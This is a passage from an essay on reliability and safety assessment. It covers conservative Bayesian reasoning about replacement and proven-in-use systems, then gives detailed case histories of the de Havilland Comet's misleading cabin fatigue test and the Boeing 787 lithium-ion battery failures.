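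Regulators also limit the risk by introducing new aircraft gradually. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby presents a reconstruction of the reasoning behind aircraft software certification, which he credits to Strigini and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo. Only a few aircraft enter service at first, so flight tests need to justify confidence only in the first six months or so. Those months of flying, with passengers on board, then provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are in service, and the authorities can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. This explains how it can be reasonable to certify an aircraft long before anyone could have shown that it meets the billion-hour standard.

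### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

The model has only two possible failure rates, whereas a full Bayesian analysis needs a starting probability for every possible rate. An assessor seldom has grounds for so many numbers. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 80% sure a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The analyst then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits her statement and uses the one that gives the worst prediction after the tests.

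*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to two systems. It examines how much a belief that the new system is at least as safe as the old one should count in an assessment. Regulators already accept informal versions of this reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave the railway at least as safe as before.

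The hypothetical case is an emergency system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and a replacement that does the same job in the same plant. The assessor is c% sure that the replacement is at least as reliable as the original. The replacement has passed every test, and the tests fairly represent real demands. Its chance of failing is the same on each demand, independently of the others. These conditions favour transferring judgement from the old system to the new one, since only the system has changed.

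Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected probability of failure is 11%, because her beliefs don't rule out a system that fails every time. The table shows how this figure changes as the new system passes tests, and how it changes if she can also justify a 50% probability that the old system has no faults.

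| Tests passed by the new system | Worst-case expected probability of failure per demand | The same, with a 50% chance that the old system is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, the figure never falls below one in 1,000, however many tests the replacement passes. The assessor has given no probability that either system is better than that, so the analyst can always assume that both are no better. If the assessor allows that the old system may be perfect, the replacement may be perfect too, and further tests can keep improving the figure. An assessor therefore needs to know both that the old system met its target and how likely it is to have been much better.

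Littlewood and colleagues also found that an argument that sounds cautious can be too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might assign it the old system's probabilities, update them with the new test results, and believe that she has erred on the safe side. Passed tests make it more likely that the new system is one of the very good ones, but she knows only that it is no worse than the old system, which may not have been very good. In one of their examples, after 100,000 passed tests, this method gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case consistent with her beliefs is 26 in a million.

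The researchers chose these numbers for illustration, and they knew of no real assessment that had stated c as a number. They give good reasons why c should be below 100%. A programmer who fixes a bug may introduce another. A new component can also meet its own specification better than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification is wrong about what the system needs. Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses the assumption that each test is independent of the others.

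### Proven in use

Engineers sometimes cite a system's safe record to justify using the same system in new surroundings, which they call a proven-in-use argument. For example, a company may want to use a controller in a chemical plant because it has worked for years in food factories. At its strictest level, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a rate below one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Under the 3/T rule, showing this takes 300 million failure-free hours. Popular products can accumulate that many, but someone still has to show that the conditions during those hours resemble the new use. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it.

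IEC 61508 accepts an old system's safe record as evidence for a new one only if the two systems and their conditions of use are identical. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) says one could reasonably call this too strict. Small changes can greatly reduce reliability, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, only a little less so, though it is hard to decide how much less.

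*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles, and Salako and colleagues later used similar figures. For example, a company that has tested its cars in one city and wants to move to another must show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the average for American drivers. The 3/T rule alone would require 300 million fatality-free miles. If the company can already justify 90% confidence that its cars are a hundred times safer than that limit, about 76 million are enough.

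Suppose the company has the same 90% confidence for each city and is 95% sure that the second is no more dangerous than the first. Under the researchers' formula, a record of 460 million fatality-free miles in the first city cuts the requirement in the second to about 17 million miles, the lowest it can go. With ten billion miles in the first city, the requirement in the second would rise to about 112 million, more than if the company had no record at all.

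A longer safe record in the first city lowers confidence in the cars' safety in the second because the company has not ruled out the possibility that they are almost perfect in the first city and just miss the target in the second. This possibility fits the record better as the record grows. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find a belief in this possibility unreasonable, and they advise an assessor who gets such a result to look for evidence that rules the possibility out. For a car, this might be evidence that the same things cause accidents in both cities, which more miles in the first city cannot provide.

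### Where the probability of relevance comes from

One objection to these calculations is that q and c are themselves engineering judgements. If experts can't be trusted to estimate the failure rate of a new technology, there is little reason to trust their claim that an old record is 99% likely to apply. Stating a guess as a number may also give it more authority than it deserves, and an assessor under pressure can adjust the number until the design passes. Salako and colleagues call it "unethical and dangerous" to choose whichever statement of prior knowledge gives the most favourable result.

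The objection is correct, but an engineer who leaves q out makes the same judgement without stating it. If she assigns the old rate of 10⁻⁷ to the new system, she has set q at 100%. In the example above, q would have to be 99.99% for her doubt to raise the old rate by no more than a tenth. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for repeated success, she would need about 10,000 successful transfers of the same kind to gain that confidence from experience, and 98 to reach even 99%. If she writes q down, a colleague can ask how many such transfers there have been.

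A written number also lets people work backwards from an assessment. Littlewood and colleagues suggest taking an optimistic assessment and calculating how sure the assessor would have to be that the new system is an improvement to reach it. An implausible figure means the assessment is implausible too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, derive confidence in a safety argument from how it divides its main claim into smaller ones, which lets critics dispute one part at a time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes that AI developers also state their confidence that a system is safe to deploy as a probability.

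Past safety claims could provide better evidence for q. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often these claims have been wrong, and how badly. The results would give assessors a starting point, but an average over past aircraft would be less useful for an aircraft with an unusual new material.

Engineers can also test for the mechanism they are worried about. Suppose a test would expose the mechanism nine times out of ten if it were present, and would never raise a false alarm. If the system passes, the probability that the mechanism is present falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the expected failure rate falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A longer record with the old systems could not achieve this. But the engineers must be right about what the test would expose. If the test differs from service in some way they have overlooked, it may fail to expose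 the mechanism.

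## The de Havilland Comet and its misleading fatigue test

In 1953 the British manufacturer de Havilland tested whether metal fatigue would weaken the cabin of its jet airliner, the Comet. Its engineers repeatedly raised and released the pressure inside part of a cabin, and this specimen lasted nearly twice as long as the firm expected a Comet to fly. Within seven months of the test, two Comets had broken up in the air, one after about 1,290 flights and the other after about 900. The engineers were right to test for fatigue, but an earlier strength test had altered their specimen, so it no longer resembled the cabins in service.

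The main source for what de Havilland's engineers did and believed is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Lord Cohen, a judge, led the inquiry, with three technical experts as assessors.

### Familiar methods outside their range

De Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946. Jet engines offered high speed, but to carry a profitable load far enough, the aircraft had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, and its structure had to be as light as possible. Passengers needed air at a comfortable pressure, so the working difference between the pressure inside and outside the cabin, which the engineers called P, was 8¼ pounds per square inch (lb/sq in), about 50% more than usual.

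The court found that the designers relied on "well established methods" while "going outside the range of previous experience". They knew this, so they decided to test every part of the cabin structure thoroughly.

Repeated loading can eventually break a metal part through fatigue, even if each load is much smaller than the steady load the part could carry. A cabin goes through one loading cycle per flight, as the pressure difference builds up during the climb and disappears during the descent. The closer the stress comes to the level that would break the metal at once, the fewer cycles the part will survive. Steel can withstand repeated stress indefinitely if the stress is low enough, but aluminium alloys generally cannot. Parts made to the same drawing also differ widely in how long they last, which engineers call scatter.

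Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that, contrary to popular belief, fatigue was known when de Havilland designed the Comet. Engineers had identified it in railway failures in the 1840s. But most of their experience was with parts such as engine components, which fail after many thousands or even millions of cycles at low stress. Lord Cohen's assessors noted that failures after a few thousand cycles at high stress were comparatively rare and had less familiar symptoms. Between 1949 and 1951 aircraft designers learned that gusts could crack wings unexpectedly early, and they began to test wings by repeated loading. They did not realise until about mid-1952 that cabins might need the same testing.

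De Havilland's engineers relied on a rule of thumb that a cabin would not fail by fatigue at its working pressure, P, if it had survived 2P undamaged. The Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, and other experts shared this belief. The rule was plausible because a cabin that can withstand 2P seems to be under only moderate stress in service, and moderate stress means a long fatigue life. After the accidents, Walker (1956) wrote in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* that the fatigue life of cabins could be more critical "than had generally been supposed".

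### The evidence that reassured the designers

British and international rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ times its working pressure (P) and to hold together up to 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P. It built two test sections, one of them the front 26 feet of the cabin, with typical windows, hatches and a door. The engineers were especially worried about a window or door failing, which experience had shown to be a serious risk, so they also tested separate window panels. One withstood nearly 20 lb/sq in, about 2.4P.

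De Havilland raised the front section to pressures between P and 2P about 30 times according to one passage of the court's report, and about 20 times according to another. The company also applied a pressure slightly above P to it 2,000 times. It did not intend this as a fatigue test, but the court thought it had added to the company's confidence.

In 1952 de Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, learned of the concern about cabin fatigue through a committee on military aircraft. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that manufacturers apply 1¼P to a cabin 15,000 times. The 15,000 cycles represented an aircraft's life, and the extra quarter allowed for scatter. The next month de Havilland began applying P to its old front section, and did so about 16,000 times. By September the section had been through 18,000 cycles in all, when its skin failed by fatigue at the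 corner of a window.

The firm's target was about 10,000 flights over ten years, and in July no Comet had made more than about 800. De Havilland concluded that the cabin was safe "with an ample margin". The engineers had seen a Comet cabin fail by fatigue at a window corner, but how long it had lasted reassured them.

Even if the specimen had been unaltered, 18,000 cycles would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. De Havilland had used P instead of the proposed 1¼P, which left no allowance for variation in fatigue life. The court later accepted that when stress is high, the longest-lived of a set of identical structures may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. If the specimen were one of the strongest, the weakest Comet might have lasted only 2,000 flights, a fifth of the target.

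### Two losses and a test in a water tank

On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services. A committee from BOAC, the Air Registration Board and de Havilland then considered possible causes, including fire, loss of control, fatigue in the wing and a defective window panel, but had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. The chairman explained that fatigue seemed much more likely in the wing, because the load on a cabin changes far less often. Harper and the chief designer still believed that the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin.

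De Havilland and BOAC modified the aircraft to cover, in the words of the Board's chairman, "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The fatigue test had therefore misled the engineers both when they judged the design and when they looked for the cause of the first accident.

Both aircraft had passed a pressure test at 11 lb/sq in, a third above P, about two months before they broke up. A cabin could evidently pass such a test with little of its fatigue life left.

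The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, then tested a complete Comet that had already made about 1,230 flights. Its engineers put the cabin in a tank and filled both with water, because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They pumped in more water to reproduce the pressure of each flight and bent the wings to imitate gusts. The cabin failed at the corner of an escape hatch after 3,057 flights, real and simulated, according to both the court's photograph captions and *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019). The court's text rounds the figure to 3,060.

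An Italian fishing boat later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof that showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole. The court concluded that fatigue had destroyed that cabin. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the court could say only that the same cause was possible there. It based this on the similar height and time since take-off, and on the condition of the bodies. A third Comet had crashed in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953. Kobayashi and Terada write in *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* that experts now blame fatigue for that accident too, but the official cause is still the storm.

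Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced about Elba. He thought two cabins were unlikely to fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average life. The RAE replied that the longest of the three lives was little more than three times the shortest, which was well within normal scatter. A single test could not show whether 3,057 flights was typical. The tank test also left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, and the RAE estimated that the same cabin would have lasted only about 2,500 flights in service. Tye agreed that he could not name any other cause that the RAE had failed to consider.

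The RAE later tested another Comet that had been in service, this time without loading the wings. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) report seeing the first crack after 5,248 cycles and judging the cabin close to bursting after 6,042. The table compares the five cabins.

| Cabin | Loads | Cycles or flights at failure |
|---|---|---|
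| De Havilland's front section, after pressures of up to 2P | Pressure only | 18,000 |
| Second RAE aircraft | Service, then pressure only | 6,042 (failure imminent) |
| First RAE aircraft | Service, then pressure and wing loads | 3,057 |
| Elba aircraft | Service | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft (cause not certain) | Service | 900 |

### How the overload lengthened the specimen's life

Sir Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, suggested to the court that the earlier overloads might have prolonged the life of de Havilland's specimen. The assessors explained how this could happen. Their account, with figures from the later measurements, runs as follows:

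1. At the working pressure P, the stress at the edge of a window, near the corner, was about 43,000 lb/sq in. It was much lower in most of the surrounding skin.
2. At 2P the stress at the corner would have doubled to 86,000 if the metal had remained elastic. But the alloy broke at about 65,000 and began to stretch permanently at roughly 45,000, so the corner stretched slightly instead of breaking. The surrounding skin remained elastic.
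3. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size. The stretched metal at the corner was now a little too large for its place, and the skin around it squeezed it.
4. The next time the pressure rose to P, it had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corner apart. The corner therefore experienced much less tension than before, and fatigue cracks took longer to develop.

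A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. At 2P the stress at the corner must have been between 45,000 and 65,000 lb/sq in. Releasing the pressure would reduce it by 86,000, leaving the metal under 21,000 to 41,000 of compression. Raising the pressure to P again would add 43,000, for a peak tension of only 2,000 to 22,000. The stress would still vary by 43,000 in each cycle, but around a much lower average, to which Kobayashi and Terada attribute the longer life. The calculation assumes that the specimen's corners were as highly stressed as those the RAE measured, and that the metal did not yield again when the skin squeezed it.

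The stretching caused by the strength test was not visible on the specimen, but it had made the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service, which the specimen was supposed to represent, had never been pressurised to 2P and so lacked this added resistance.

The court called this "at any rate a partial explanation" and said that it could not be proved directly. The specimen differed from a real cabin in other ways. It lacked some of the windows, and de Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff wall fairly near the critical ones, which may have changed the stress around them. The specimen lasted about three times as long as the second RAE aircraft, which was also tested in the tank under pressure alone. The overload, the stiff wall and ordinary scatter could all have contributed to that difference, but there are too few specimens to separate their effects.

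### An average and a peak

De Havilland had estimated the stress near the window corners at 28,000 lb/sq in, less than half the breaking stress. After the tank failure, the RAE attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, close to the corners of similar windows. It inferred a stress of 43,000 lb/sq in at the edge, about two-thirds of the breaking stress.

The assessors considered it misleading to compare these numbers directly. De Havilland's figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, while the RAE's was for the point where the stress should be highest, so both could be correct for the same window. De Havilland objected that the RAE had extrapolated from the gauges to the edge, and that 43,000 at P implied an impossible 86,000 at 2P. The second objection fails because the metal stretched permanently, so the stress would not have doubled with the pressure. Hall's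 theoretical calculations also supported the RAE's estimate. The assessors concluded that the true peak was probably above 40,000, "far higher" than the designers had suspected.

Average stress is a sensible guide to whether a cabin will burst. If the stress is too high at one point, the metal there stretches and the surrounding metal takes more of the load, as happened in the 2P test. Fatigue cracks, however, start where the stress is highest, and they can start at a stress far too low to break the metal at once. The designers' estimate therefore served its purpose of designing a specimen that would pass the strength test, but they could not use it to predict how long the cabin would last. Their rule of thumb had the same weakness, because it applied a conclusion about bursting to fatigue, a different failure mechanism.

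### The story of the square windows

The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners, not the square windows that popular accounts blame for the crashes. Atkinson and colleagues give the radius of the corners as three inches. Aerossurance points out that the Elba failure started in the roof, beside one of the small windows that covered the aerials of a radio direction finder, rather than at a passenger window. In the first tank test the crack began at an escape hatch, and nobody knows where the Naples failure began.

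Atkinson and colleagues found cracks at 16 corners of windows and hatches, and every one had started at a rivet hole rather than at the edge of the opening. The general stress at the outer row of holes was only about 20,000 lb/sq in, perhaps half the stress at the edge of the opening. But they estimated that a sharp-edged hole might triple the stress locally, which would make it higher there than at the edge of the opening.

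Withey used an electron microscope to study a replica of the Elba fracture. He found a probable starting defect, about 1.5 mm long, at a bolt hole about 90 mm from the aerial window. The crack then grew under a reinforcing plate, where no inspector could have seen it. Using a modern formula for crack growth, he calculated a life of 1,272 flights, close to the actual 1,290. But the result depends heavily on the stress he assumed, a theoretical value of 128 megapascals for the skin. The RAE had measured a general stress of 69. In his formula, life varies inversely with the fifth power of stress, so the lower value would give about 28,000 flights. The stress near the aerial window was probably higher than 69, but the close match does not strongly confirm his calculation.

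The popular story is partly right, because the corners of the openings raised the stress in the surrounding skin. The court named this high stress as the fundamental cause. It was high enough for an ordinary bolt hole or a small manufacturing flaw to start a fatal crack, so De Havilland proposed thicker skin as well as redesigned windows.

### Could de Havilland have found the error?

The court found that nobody had been negligent and that de Havilland had followed what was then "good engineering practice". In *Testing the Comet*, a letter to an engineering magazine, Bent defends the designers on similar grounds, pointing out that they went beyond the regulations of the time. This is a fair answer to the question of blame, but it does not settle whether the firm could have discovered its mistake, because the Air Registration Board and other experts shared the mistaken belief and their agreement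 was not independent evidence for it.

Harper told the court that he had known the earlier overloads might lengthen the specimen's life. He had thought the margin so ample that this did not matter, and the court considered his conclusion reasonable in the state of knowledge at the time. But he had measured the margin with the very test he had reason to doubt. Suppose the overloads had multiplied the specimen's life by k, and the weakest Comet would last one-ninth as long as a specimen without them. The safe life would then be:

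18,000 ÷ (9 × k) = 2,000 ÷ k flights

If k were 2.5, the safe life would be 800 flights, which the busiest Comet had already reached. If k were 3, it would be about 670. Harper had no measurement of k. A ninefold allowance is severe because it assumes the specimen was exceptionally strong, but he had no evidence that it was typical either. He could have defended the margin for the aircraft as they stood in July 1953, but it was much harder to defend for the next few hundred flights and gave little support to a target of 10,000.

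Strain gauges could probably have warned the designers. Gauges close to the window corners of a new cabin would have shown stresses well above 28,000. During the overload test, they might also have shown that the metal did not return to its original length, and so that the specimen had changed. But a cabin has many points of high stress, and the engineers would have had to put the gauges in the right places. The RAE itself fitted no gauges for this purpose until after the first tank failure. Gauges on the outside could also mislead. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, cite an analysis by Swift, who pointed out that bending made the stress on the inside of the skin significantly higher. Designers of the period would not have included this bending in their calculations.

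An unused specimen would have been a better safeguard, because the engineers would not have needed to know where the weak point was. A test on a complete cabin includes the effects of bending and rivet holes even if nobody has thought of them. Judging by the second RAE aircraft, a test with pressure alone might have ended at around 6,000 cycles, which would have shown that the cabin could not be relied on for 10,000 flights and that the 2P rule was unsafe. With wing loads as well, it might have ended at around 3,000. The RAE began its tank test early in June 1954 and had a result by 24 June, so de Havilland could plausibly have had its own result before the Elba accident if it had started testing an unused cabin in July 1953.

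Such a result might not have grounded the fleet. A life of 6,000 cycles would still have been far more than the 800 flights that the busiest aircraft had made, and de Havilland might have decided that it had years to strengthen the cabin. But the company would have had a reason to look for the high stresses. When the RAE's cabin failed after about 3,000 cycles, the RAE immediately inferred that these stresses existed and measured them.

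The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study for engineers, identifies the reuse of the specimen as de Havilland's "significant misstep". Britain accordingly changed its rules, and from July 1956 it required manufacturers to carry out a repeated loading test on a complete cabin that had "not been used previously for strength test work".

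## Lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787 and after

De Havilland's fatigue test misled its engineers because the specimen differed from the cabins in service. About half a century later, Boeing relied on a test with a similar weakness for its 787. The 787 was the first large airliner to use permanently installed lithium-ion batteries for main battery power and for starting its auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Boeing predicted that a battery cell would vent, bursting its safety valve and releasing smoke or hot gas, about once in 10 million flight hours. When two batteries failed nine days apart in January 2013, the fleet had flown only 51,662 hours.

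On 7 January cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic saw flames at the case of the auxiliary battery. The airline had owned the aircraft for 18 days. On 16 January the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed over Japan. The pilots landed at Takamatsu, and four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. Regulators then grounded the 787 worldwide. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) covers the Boston fire, and the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) covers the Takamatsu incident.

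### How thermal runaway starts and spreads

The 787's battery weighs 28 kg and has eight cells, each about the size of a thick hardback book. A cell contains long strips of metal foil, rolled up and pressed flat. A thin plastic film, the separator, keeps the positive foil from touching the negative one, and a flammable liquid, the electrolyte, carries charge between them. Thermal runaway after an internal short circuit goes roughly as follows:

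1. The positive and negative foils make contact, perhaps through a speck of metal or a damaged separator. Current rushes through the contact and heats the cell.
2. Above a certain temperature, about 62°C in the 787's cells, the materials inside begin to react and produce heat of their own. If the cell cannot lose this heat quickly enough, it keeps getting hotter.
3. The separator melts, so the foils touch in more places. Gas builds up until the safety valve bursts and the cell vents.
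4. The hot cell heats its neighbours. If they become hot enough, they go through the same process, and the failure can spread through the whole battery.

Larger cells make the problem worse. Ahmad Pesaran of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory explained in Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner* that smaller cells lose heat faster. Years of experience with small telephone cells therefore gave engineers limited guidance about the large cells in an airliner.

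Experience with older aircraft batteries offered little guidance on lithium-ion ones, because the older types were lead-acid or nickel-cadmium, whose electrolytes do not burn. In 2006 the FAA decided that its battery rules did not adequately cover lithium-ion technology, and in 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, these were the same as the conditions the FAA had written for the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, although the two batteries differed in capacity and layout.

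Boeing also carried over the 70°C maximum operating temperature of the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft, but the NTSB found that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at 62°C. GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the cells, had looked for a safe limit by heating cells until they vented. This method can miss slow damage, since some commercial cells held at their self-heating temperature have taken two days to reach thermal runaway. The mistaken limit probably did not cause the two failures, because the equipment bays are normally at 10 to 15°C.

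### The estimate of one venting in 10 million hours

The 787's cells had no service record, so GS Yuasa estimated their failure rate from the record of about 14,000 large industrial cells that it had made in a similar way. It had received no reports of failures among them. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, GS Yuasa assumed that failures happen at random at a constant rate, and used the industrial cells' total operating time to calculate an upper limit on that rate with 60% confidence. It then adjusted the result for cell size.

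A record of T failure-free hours gives a limit of about 0.92/T at 60% confidence, compared with 3/T at the usual 95%. Neither inquiry gives T, but if all 14,000 cells had run for just one year, it would be about 123 million cell-hours. For a battery of eight cells, without the adjustment for size, the limits would be:

- At 60% confidence: 8 × 0.92 ÷ 123 million ≈ 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- At 95% confidence: 8 × 3 ÷ 123 million ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

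One year of service would therefore have been enough to support Boeing's figure of 10⁻⁷ at 60% confidence, and about two years would have been enough at 95%. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought GS Yuasa should have used 90% or 95%, but this would have raised the estimate only two- or threefold. The actual failure rate was nearly a hundred times the 95% limit. Each 787 carries two of these batteries, so two failures in 51,662 flight hours is about 190 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for each battery. Counting the hours the aircraft spent parked would lower this rate, but by a factor of about eleven at most, because the first 787 had entered service only 16 months earlier.

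If cells had vented once in 10 million flight hours, as Boeing estimated, the chance of two or more failures by 16 January would have been about 1 in 75,000, or about 1 in 19,000 if the estimate applied to each of the two batteries separately. Two failures are too few to measure the rate precisely, but even the low end of a 95% confidence interval is almost 50 times Boeing's estimate.

GS Yuasa had plenty of data, but it came from cells in industrial use. The NTSB accepted that the method was normal practice for components under similar stresses, but found no documented comparison between the industrial cells' service conditions and those on an airliner. Changes of altitude, for example, affect only the aircraft battery, and the NTSB warned that such stresses could cause failures never seen in the industrial cells.

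GS Yuasa did consider one difference between the two cells, a slight one in their chemistry. The company judged that this could change only the effect of a failure and not its probability, which it thought depended more on mechanical design and manufacturing. Even if this engineering judgement about which attributes were relevant was correct, none of the industrial cells had failed, so Boeing needed a test to find out what a failing cell would do to its neighbours.

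### One nail test

In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged prototype battery to create an internal short circuit. The cell heated up and vented smoke. The neighbouring cells warmed but did not vent, and there was no fire. Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would affect only one cell and that the aircraft's ventilation could deal with the smoke.

This conclusion mattered because Boeing classed smoke without fire as hazardous but smoke with fire as catastrophic, and only the catastrophic class fell under the billion-hour standard. If a short circuit in one cell could set the battery on fire, the rate at which Boeing expected cells to vent could have been a hundred times the acceptable limit. But a single test without spread is very weak evidence. Even if half of all short circuits spread to other cells, one test would have had an even chance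 of showing no spread.

GS Yuasa's test battery also differed from the one on a 787 because it had no wire connecting its metal case to electrical ground. Investigators later repeated the nail test under various conditions.

| Who ran the test | Temperature at the start | Was the case grounded? | Cells that vented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Ambient | No | 1 |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | No | 1 |
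| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | Yes | 8 |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 70°C | Yes | 4 when the test ended |
| Laboratory working for the NTSB | 11–14°C | Yes | 1 |
| Laboratory working for the NTSB | 70°C | No | 8 |

The Japan Transport Safety Board attributes the difference between its two tests at 30°C to the grounding of the battery case. When the damaged cell swells, it presses against a metal bar that holds the cells in place and is in electrical contact with the case. If the case is grounded, a large current can then flow from the cell through the bar, the case and the ground wire. In the test with a ground wire, this current reached 1,630 amperes. As the cell and the bar touched and separated, they produced electric arcs like those used in welding, which added enough heat to drive the other cells into thermal runaway. The investigators found no trace of arcing in the test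 without a ground wire.

The damage to the Takamatsu battery supports this explanation, since the same cell had welded to the bar. But the American tests show that grounding was not the only factor. The failure spread without a ground wire at 70°C and did not spread with one at 11–14°C, perhaps because the wire melted within 30 seconds of the cell venting. The colder test also left out some of the other paths to ground on a real aircraft. The Japanese investigators had connected the battery charger only in their grounded tests, and in the one at 70°C a spark from the test equipment started a fire.

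The simplest explanation is that heat and grounding both help a failure spread, and that the 2006 test had little of either, but nobody ran enough tests to separate their effects from chance. How engineers create the short circuit also matters. *Testing the Limits* (Werfelman, 2014) reports that the NTSB tried three methods on single cells and measured maximum temperatures from about 240 to 375°C at the same place on the case. A company that tests with only one method may therefore underestimate how much heat a real failure would release.

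### A known hazard that Boeing ruled out

In March 2006, eight months before the nail test, the FAA warned in a paper that lithium-ion batteries were "significantly more susceptible" than older types to internal failures that could cause thermal runaway. One of its special conditions required the design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. But according to Werfelman, Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that when the FAA certified the 787, they had believed that only overcharging could cause such a rise.

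The engineers had good reason to worry about overcharging. When GS Yuasa deliberately overcharged a cell, the Japan Transport Safety Board reports, flames like those of a blowtorch burned through the battery case. Boeing therefore required protection that would make overcharging extremely improbable. The engineers put most of their effort into preventing overcharging because they had seen it cause a fire, and they concluded from a single nail test that an internal short circuit would not cause one.

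In *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, the software safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2014) asks how anyone could fail to anticipate thermal runaway from an internal short circuit. He points to two incidents during development that should have made Boeing reconsider. In November 2006 a prototype battery caught fire at the company developing the charger, and in July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the aircraft's electrical system.

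The first incident supports his criticism better than the second. Investigators of the 2006 fire suspected that an internal short circuit came first and that at least one other cell was then overcharged. Boeing and its suppliers responded by improving protection against charging faults. In 2009 only one cell vented, and a Boeing representative later cited this as evidence for the company's belief that a failure would not spread. The NTSB objected that the 2009 test was not designed to show whether a failure would spread. But the incident should at least have raised doubts that cells would vent only rarely. Boeing's partners attributed it to an internal short circuit after repeated over-discharging and rapid recharging, a pattern of use that the industrial record might not have covered.

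Boeing had considered the possibility that runaway would spread, but its safety assessment did not state or explain the assumption that this would not happen. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA therefore had no explicit claim to challenge. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the FAA did hear about the nail test at a briefing and agreed to leave a short-circuit test out of the certification programme. The NTSB found no discussion of the assumption in the available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA.

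The FAA's draft guidance, which Boeing said it was following, recommended extra caution in the analysis or the design whenever engineers could not fully justify a critical assumption. Boeing could have designed the installation to withstand a fire in the whole battery even though the company did not expect one.

### The redesign and its record

Boeing did this after the fleet was grounded, with help from more than a dozen outside battery experts, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Investigators never found the cause of the short circuits. The Japan Transport Safety Board suspected that charging in the cold had contributed by depositing lithium metal inside the cells, probably in combination with another factor. The NTSB visited GS Yuasa's factory and found that its process could wrinkle the foil and leave metal particles in the cells, and that its scanners were too coarse to detect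 such defects reliably. In another test, repeated high-current discharges heated a poor connection in one cell to 157°C and melted part of the separator, but the battery's temperature sensors did not detect the overheating.

Boeing did not know which of these causes to remove, so it tried to make each less likely and to make any failure harmless. It added insulation between the cells, improved drainage and narrowed the battery's operating voltage range. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke, heat and gas from a burning battery out of the aircraft. In Strigini's terms, the enclosure supports a backup claim, because it should protect the aircraft even if engineers are wrong about how often cells fail or whether a failure spreads. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013.

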